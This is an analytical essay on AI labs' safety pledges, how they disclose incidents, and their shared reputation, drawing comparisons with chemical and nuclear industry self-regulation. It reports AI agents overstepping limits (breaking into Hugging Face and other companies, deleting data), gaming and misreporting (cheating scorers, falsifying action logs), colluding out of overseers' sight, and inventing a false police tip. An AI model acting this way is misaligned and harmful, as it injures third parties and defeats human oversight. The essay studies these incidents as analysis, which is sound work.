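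Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic had therefore carried out a version of the unilateral pause it no longer promised, although holding back a release is a smaller step than halting development.

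### A promise without agreed wording

Anthropic may have made an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. People had no text of that promise to argue over, unlike the policy the company later rewrote. Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer on AI, understood much the same, and others remembered this as the general feeling around the company in about 2022.

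In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it believed was noticeably better than any other model available. When asked, the company said it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. The dispute over its position on such advances resumed that June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some thought Anthropic might have a private definition of a "meaningful" advance that allowed small ones. Others replied that it deserved no credit for a definition it had never explained.

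Nobody can settle whether Anthropic broke this promise, because there is no agreed version of it. It is also unclear whether a rival changed Anthropic's mind. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 came between the assurances people remember and Claude 3, but that order of events doesn't establish a cause. By November 2026 Amodei was defending a different position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he writes that a company in the lead has more power to move others towards safer practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

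### How companies scored on the 2023 and 2024 pledges

Written pledges are easier to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments or joined them later. It uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and grades each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

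Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company with that score may still protect its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. But if it discloses nothing, neither the public nor its rivals can tell whether it kept its promise.

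In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by a summit in France the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that existed by late 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

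These marks rate what the frameworks contain, so a company could score poorly and still follow its own framework perfectly. The researchers also found that companies generally did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development. A lab that has never named such a level can keep going when a competitor pulls ahead without contradicting anything it has published. Both studies describe a single period, so neither can show whether a company's conduct got worse after a rival's move.

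### Late reports and shorter tests

Several companies have released models without publishing safety documentation at the same time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework for the February 2025 summit and promised to finish it within three months, but didn't publish the final version until August. It launched Grok 4 in July and didn't publish the model card until August.

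Google and OpenAI explained their omissions by how they classified the models, and neither said that a competitor's conduct had changed its standards. Competition may well have contributed, since all of this happened during a few months of competing launches and a company in a hurry has a reason to leave the paperwork until later. But the public record doesn't show that it did, and disorganisation or a convenient reading of the rules would also explain the timing.

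The evidence about testing is stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o because executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI shortened a safety test because of a rival's schedule. But it was responding to Google's publicity, and Google had not dropped any safeguard of its own.

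In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days, when it had once given them months. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep the company's competitive edge. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports. The framework relies more on automated tests, with deeper reviews where needed. Automation can make a shorter test as good as a longer one, so the time spent on testing is a poor measure of its quality, but it is harder to dismiss complaints from staff that they had too little time.

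### Do conditional promises lower the standard?

Critics of the clauses on rivals fear that they will lead every lab to lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful one. In the scoring example, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 after a rival released a model at 3, and a third lab with a similar clause could then do the same. The scores would stop falling just above 3, because OpenAI's clause doesn't permit it to go lower than the rival. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't include that limit.

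Defenders of conditional promises can answer that an unconditional promise has little value if everyone expects the company to abandon it under pressure. If a lab would give way once a careless rival took its customers, saying so in advance is more honest and lets others plan around what it will actually do. A conditional promise can also be stronger in the cases it covers. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead applies when delay would harm it least and when no rival's carelessness could excuse going ahead.

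The strength of this argument depends on whether a clause can raise a lab's safety requirements as well as lower them. OpenAI's clause can only loosen its requirements. In its appendix, Anthropic also commits to matching better protections at other labs, which is closer to what a lab in an assurance game would need to offer its rivals. If two labs both adopted that rule, an improvement by one would put pressure on the other to match it.

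The firmest version of Anthropic's matching rule applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. As with the four fairly reliable rivals in the assurance game, that condition could easily fail even if each competitor would probably meet it. A single lab that kept all its safeguards but disclosed too little about them could release Anthropic from the duty to wait.

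## How have public incidents changed which labs look reckless?

In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing a powerful model without a safety report, and one of them called this reckless. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Recklessness had become harder to treat as one company's failing, although a lawsuit or formal investigation still has to name a particular company.

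### The criticism of xAI in 2025

Just before xAI released Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI later apologised. But researchers at rival labs objected mainly to Grok 4's missing system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and a departure from what the other major labs did. Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, a behaviour xAI had not documented.

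Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* quotes a post by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had hesitated to comment on a competitor but wrote that "it's not about competition". OpenAI and Google had themselves been late with safety reports that spring, but Nolan noted that most leading labs had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models.

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. xAI had never joined the 2023 White House commitments, under which other labs promised to report such results, but it had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which also call for openness about a model's capabilities and risks.

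The criticism may have led xAI to publish its model card and overdue safety framework sooner than it otherwise would have, in August 2025. Marks had compared xAI with its competitors rather than with a fixed standard, so xAI was penalized for looking worse than other labs. This kind of penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it stops working if the other labs start to look careless too.

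### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It later invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results.

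The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages through software they shared. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this software to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and got into its servers on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents ran code on dozens of those servers and obtained some private data.

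According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's initial account was roughly that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. But the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would disqualify any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the route, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

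The agents' chains of thought show that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway, because they expected the cheating research to be useful to the group and tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the rest. A few refused. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents falsified records of their actions, though these were small trials, apparently aimed at the scorer rather than human overseers.

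OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It has since estimated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate supports the case for readable reasoning, but the incident also shows that a lab can have readable reasoning and fail to monitor it.

### How OpenAI's account developed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't identify whose. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had spent almost a week attacking OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the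 day before this announcement, OpenAI had described another case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised a full investigation. Others in the industry quickly pressed for more. Fortune (2026) reported that at a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident. When Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account a few days later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. But OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's account, and it gave a talk on the incident at a security conference in early August.

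OpenAI published its full report on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The company openly acknowledged that it had missed signs. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the end of May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. Security staff repaired it and tests resumed, but the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the messages were. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

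OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the early signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Some readers objected that the company was taking credit for an independent inquiry while controlling its terms. They wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

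Wijk and colleagues said they knew a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI extended their visit from two days to six and gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the chains of thought intact. METR had proposed a broader inquiry for such cases, which would also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

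### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching 141,006 of its test runs. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside testing firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

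In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic initially judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had arguably been reasonable to think the systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after a closer study led it to conclude that its models had favoured whatever reading of the evidence let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only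 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, which the July account had not mentioned.

In late July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and emailed the project's maintainers under invented identities. The attempt failed. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a dated log of these incidents, was surprised that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Some of the institute's other cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

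Meta's incident became public on 5 August, the day the company launched a coding agent. After the news site The Information broke the story, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test that Irregular ran. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's first statement brief and vague.

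By then, Google was one of the few large labs with no such incident on the public record, as Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. On 18 September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again in tests by Irregular. Google had known since July. It said it hadn't considered public disclosure necessary because Gemini hadn't harmed the companies and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real.

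These cases were milder than OpenAI's in an important respect. OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then organised themselves in large numbers. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explained that the test environment at Anthropic and Meta had been left open by mistake. Each of Anthropic's incidents also involved only a single agent.

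OpenAI's total also kept growing. In September, four outside researchers reported that its agents had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. A week later, three of them reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

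On 28 July OpenAI had written that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. These discoveries don't necessarily contradict that, but outsiders had to make them. By 16 October OpenAI had published a list of 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Because most of the cases were months old, the length of the list is better evidence that people had begun to look harder than that the agents were getting worse.

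### Minor harm, late notice

In two incidents, the delay hurt the lab's reputation more than the agent's actions did. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said staff could now step in immediately and stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't, according to a news report that Willison quotes.

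The other case began on 18 July, three days before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the site gave no description. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

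The police department's system marked the tip as spam and no detective acted on it. That was lucky, because a false witness in a murder case could waste investigators' time or point them towards an innocent person. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In the same disclosure, Anthropic described other unintended actions on real websites. The New York Times learned that these included 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department site. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

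### Who told the public, and how soon?

Complaints about late disclosure can conflate the time a lab takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to tell people. The labs look quite different depending on which delay is measured.

| Incident | From event to discovery by the lab | From discovery to public disclosure | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI |
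| Anthropic, first three cybersecurity cases | Up to 3 or 4 months | 6 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth case | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | 1 to 3 months | 7 to 11 weeks | The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 72 days | 11 days | Anthropic |

The nine days for Hugging Face run from the break-in on 11 July to the day OpenAI connected it with its own agents. But an OpenAI team had first seen agents using the message board in late May, so the company took almost two months to understand what was happening. Its one-day disclosure is less impressive because the victim had already gone public and was investigating. Meta is missing from the table because its first statement didn't include enough information to calculate either delay.

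Anthropic was slow to notice its incidents but fairly quick to report them. In the case of the police tip, detection took 72 of the 83 days, so a strict rule on prompt reporting would have shortened the delay by at most 11 days. Google is the only lab in the table that clearly chose to stay silent about something it knew. Its reasons aren't absurd, since companies often disclose a security lapse only to the affected parties. But by then four companies had had trouble in tests run by the same firm, and if Google had disclosed what it knew in July, people could have seen sooner how widespread the problem was.

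OpenAI published the most about a single event, with a technical report, a timeline and an outside investigation. Anthropic released one full transcript of the Mythos 5 case so that others could check its analysis, and publicly corrected its reading of the evidence. Both companies' first explanations made their models' behaviour seem easier to understand than it turned out to be. OpenAI said its models were trying to get test answers, and Anthropic said its models were honestly mistaken about where they were. A lab that publishes quickly will sometimes get the story wrong, so speed counts for less if nobody inside or outside the company checks the account later.

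### One company or the whole industry?

The first demands after the Hugging Face attack were aimed at OpenAI. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and argued that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety. As other labs made their own admissions, more people began to describe the problem as general. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing a supplier.

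In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) criticised the industry's testing norms, called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, and rejected misconfiguration as an excuse. Irregular played a part in incidents at four labs, which suggests a weakness that the industry shared but also gives each lab someone else to blame. Meta attributed the error to Irregular in its statement, while Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

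On 3 September, legislators from New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It referred to agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It named no company and addressed its demand for jointly agreed limits to every frontier lab. Nine days later, the heads of the leading labs publicly endorsed a slower pace of development.

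Legal action has been narrower. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's admission that staff saw warning signs in May could matter a good deal to that claim. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

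Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The reported plan does not mention Google or Meta, although both have confirmed break-ins. OpenAI's case was by far the most serious, but severity alone does not easily explain why Anthropic is on the list and Google is not. Anthropic has disclosed more incidents and published far more evidence that investigators could use.

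The public was uneasy about AI well before these incidents. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, up from 37% in 2021. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't show that the incidents increased concern. They also don't show whether people blamed OpenAI in particular or AI companies in general.

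### Acting as if it had happened to them

Amodei made the fullest case that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In his September essay calling for pacing, he argued that people could too easily dismiss the attack as one company's failure or because it had done little damage. He thought a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

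Part of this is a forecast that nobody can check yet, but the rest has reasonable support. OpenAI traced the attack partly to reward hacking, which other labs also struggle with, and Anthropic found milder forms of the same recklessness in its own models. However, no other lab has reported agents coordinating on anything like this scale, and a company that had kept its agents properly apart might reasonably think it had less to fix. It would need to have checked that they were apart, though, because OpenAI had also believed its agents were working alone.

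A lab that took Amodei's advice would presumably search its records, tell the people affected, let outsiders examine what it found and tighten its controls. Anthropic had done much of this before he wrote the essay. After its first search missed a case, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators at least eight weeks, lets them look beyond the dates of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information with them. This is considerably more than OpenAI had granted.

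But Anthropic had also used its July report to explain how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, and it later gave up part of that argument. In response to the Hugging Face incident, it spent the summer tightening its cybersecurity tests, which were the ones most like OpenAI's. It didn't turn off live internet access in other evaluations until October, after it had found the false police tip.

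Google apparently already knew about Gemini's break-ins when Anthropic urged other labs on 30 July to carry out similar reviews. On 12 September, Demis Hassabis wrote that Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The Wall Street Journal's story came six days later. If the Hugging Face attack had happened to Google, Google could hardly have decided that the public didn't need to know.

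Musk also endorsed the essay. xAI appears to have published neither a report of an incident like these nor the results of any search for one. Grok may never have broken into anyone's systems, or xAI may not have looked. Researchers at rival labs called this sort of silence reckless in 2025, but it kept xAI out of most of the bad headlines about runaway agents in 2026.

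## Does fear of looking reckless make labs safer?

By late 2026 most frontier labs had something to be embarrassed about. Embarrassment makes a lab safer only if it harms the lab and better safeguards are the easiest way to avoid that harm. The chemical industry was in a similar position after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. American chemical companies set up a joint safety programme, and investors stopped punishing the whole industry for one company's accident. But the programme's members cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it.

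### Who can make recklessness expensive

Recruits have unusual power over AI labs because few people can build a frontier model, and those who can are able to choose their employer. Many of them care about safety, judging by the 1,171 lab employees who signed the July statement on pacing. But signing a statement is easier than turning down a job, and Meta has used money to recruit researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

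A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems bears the consequences of what the agent does there, so it has a direct reason to avoid a careless supplier. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has much less reason to do so, and the victims of a break-in may not be customers at all.

Investors can punish a company within days. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), examined 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The average accident injured three or four employees and lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4% within five days. A death lowered it by a further 2.6%. Bigger companies lost much less. If AI is similar, Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, would be hurt less by an accident than OpenAI or Anthropic. Insurers reacted to Bhopal too, and one broker said at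 the time that it had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything involving chemicals, however safe.

Courts and regulators can impose the largest penalties, but they act slowly and need evidence. Besides California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves.

Recruits and customers have to choose among existing labs, so unlike courts or regulators, they have little influence if every lab is careless.

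### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful lab can use these pressures to improve its competitors. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few do so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

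The mechanism is plausible, since a company can dismiss a critic more easily than it can replace a researcher it wanted to hire. But Amodei names no practice, company or number, and the story makes his own company look good. New hires also have a reason to tell their chief executive that they joined for admirable reasons.

The public record only partly supports the claim that fear of looking reckless makes labs safer. After Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. xAI produced its overdue safety documents soon after researchers at rival labs criticised the company. But governments were asking for such frameworks at the time, so imitation may not be the main reason labs published them. Publishing a document is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

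Labs can also follow one another in loosening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous limit. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models. This doesn't prove that they copied one another, but once all four had loosened their commitments, critics could no longer shame one by pointing to the other three.

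Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, but he believes Anthropic's record justifies the speedup. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows how fast or how carefully the other labs would have moved if Anthropic had stayed behind. He also says that a company that isn't leading can still push other labs to be more careful, to some extent. If so, Anthropic could have had some of that influence while speeding up the field less.

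### When one company's accident hurts all of them

Outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one in the same industry, so an accident at one makes them more suspicious of the whole industry. Barnett and King call this shared standing a "reputation commons", by analogy with a fishery that one boat can damage for everyone.

Barnett and King measured this by looking at how each accident affected the share prices of other companies, using a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the fall was about 1.1%, close to the 1.4% that the company responsible typically lost over the whole period. After the industry launched its safety programme, Responsible Care, the effect on other firms was negligible. Barnett and King checked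 whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. However, accidents accounted for only 1% or 2% of the movement in share prices, so these are small effects in noisy data.

Labs that share a reputation have a reason to police one another. Suppose an accident would cost the lab responsible $4 billion and each of four rivals $1 billion. The first lab would spend up to $4 billion to prevent it, although the industry would lose $8 billion. The rivals would gain if they could make that lab more careful for less than $4 billion in total, but each would prefer the other three to pay.

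A shared reputation also weakens the reward for being careful. If the public blames all labs for one lab's accident, rather than only the reckless ones, a lab that has spent heavily on safeguards loses nearly as much as one that has not.

It is uncertain how far AI labs share a reputation, and there seems to be no comparable study of them. Polls find unease about AI in general, and some politicians responded to the 2026 break-ins with demands on the whole industry. But a business that loses confidence in one lab's agents can switch to another's, so an accident may sometimes help a competitor. Evidence from the car industry gives labs some reason not to count on this. Barnett and King cite a study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's.

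### How chemical companies and nuclear operators policed themselves

Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry was one of these, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

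The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One of these required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox assessed the programme about a decade later in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

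King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using the companies' reports of toxic emissions. Members tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than other firms in the same line of business. From 1990 to 1996 they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. King and Lenox advise caution about the slower improvement, because it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

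Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, so pressure on chemical companies may well have worked even though membership made no visible difference. King and Lenox suggest the programme might have done more for non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them. They also describe how membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike and lets a poor performer claim it followed accepted practice.

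The two studies together cast doubt on the idea that a shared reputation makes an industry safer. Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. One study measured emissions and the other measured reactions to accidents, so members could have become better at preventing accidents. But Barnett and King think the protection more likely came from the information members gave the public, through thousands of plant tours and coordinated statements after accidents. Non-members benefited as much as members did. Even so, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* found signs that firms took part to sustain a generally useful institution, so free-riding does not always destroy such schemes.

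American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its founding chairman said operators had realised that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." INPO sends inspectors, including experienced staff from other operators, into every plant and keeps their reports confidential. Chief executives must answer to their peers for the findings. One executive told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately."

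INPO's influence rests on more than embarrassment. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, pressure from INPO can lead to a plant's shutdown or a change of management, and its ratings affect insurance premiums. Some members resisted in the first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the decisive factor is a federal law that makes operators insure one another against accidents. A plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO can also go to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator shut the plant down.

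In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO a success, and most later writers agree. The evidence has a different weakness from that on Responsible Care. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every American operator belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI labs |
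|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 members | Fewer | A handful in the US and several in China |
| Competition | Strong | Softened by government regulation | Intense |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and other operators | Mostly the labs, with some outside evaluators |
| Penalty | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Regulator, insurers and fellow chief executives | Some laws, but nothing legally binding in the labs' joint pledges |

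Like the nuclear operators, the labs are few and fear one another's accidents. In most other respects they are closer to the chemical companies. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on readable reasoning, like the chemical codes, lets each company decide how much is enough. AI labs also compete for the same customers, while a nuclear operator loses little by showing a visiting engineer how it runs its plant. Outsiders know less about AI models than King and Lenox knew about chemical factories, because American law required chemical companies to report their emissions.

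### Ranking the labs in public

Public rankings are meant to supply some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mainly from public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral failed.

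Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests behaviour instead of policies. On 1 December it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines grades from the index with these cheating rates, some taken directly from the tracker and others from InternetUA's report on it, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

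| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating, selected models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% each |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7, 50.9% |

OpenAI's newest models cheated least, although its agents had attacked Hugging Face five months earlier. Someone who chose a supplier based on the summer's headlines would have avoided OpenAI. Google's results vary so widely that the company's reputation is a poor guide to any one of its models. A low rate may also mean only that a model recognised the test. Earlier in 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the UK institute's capability tests. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models examined in its cybersecurity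 tests cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

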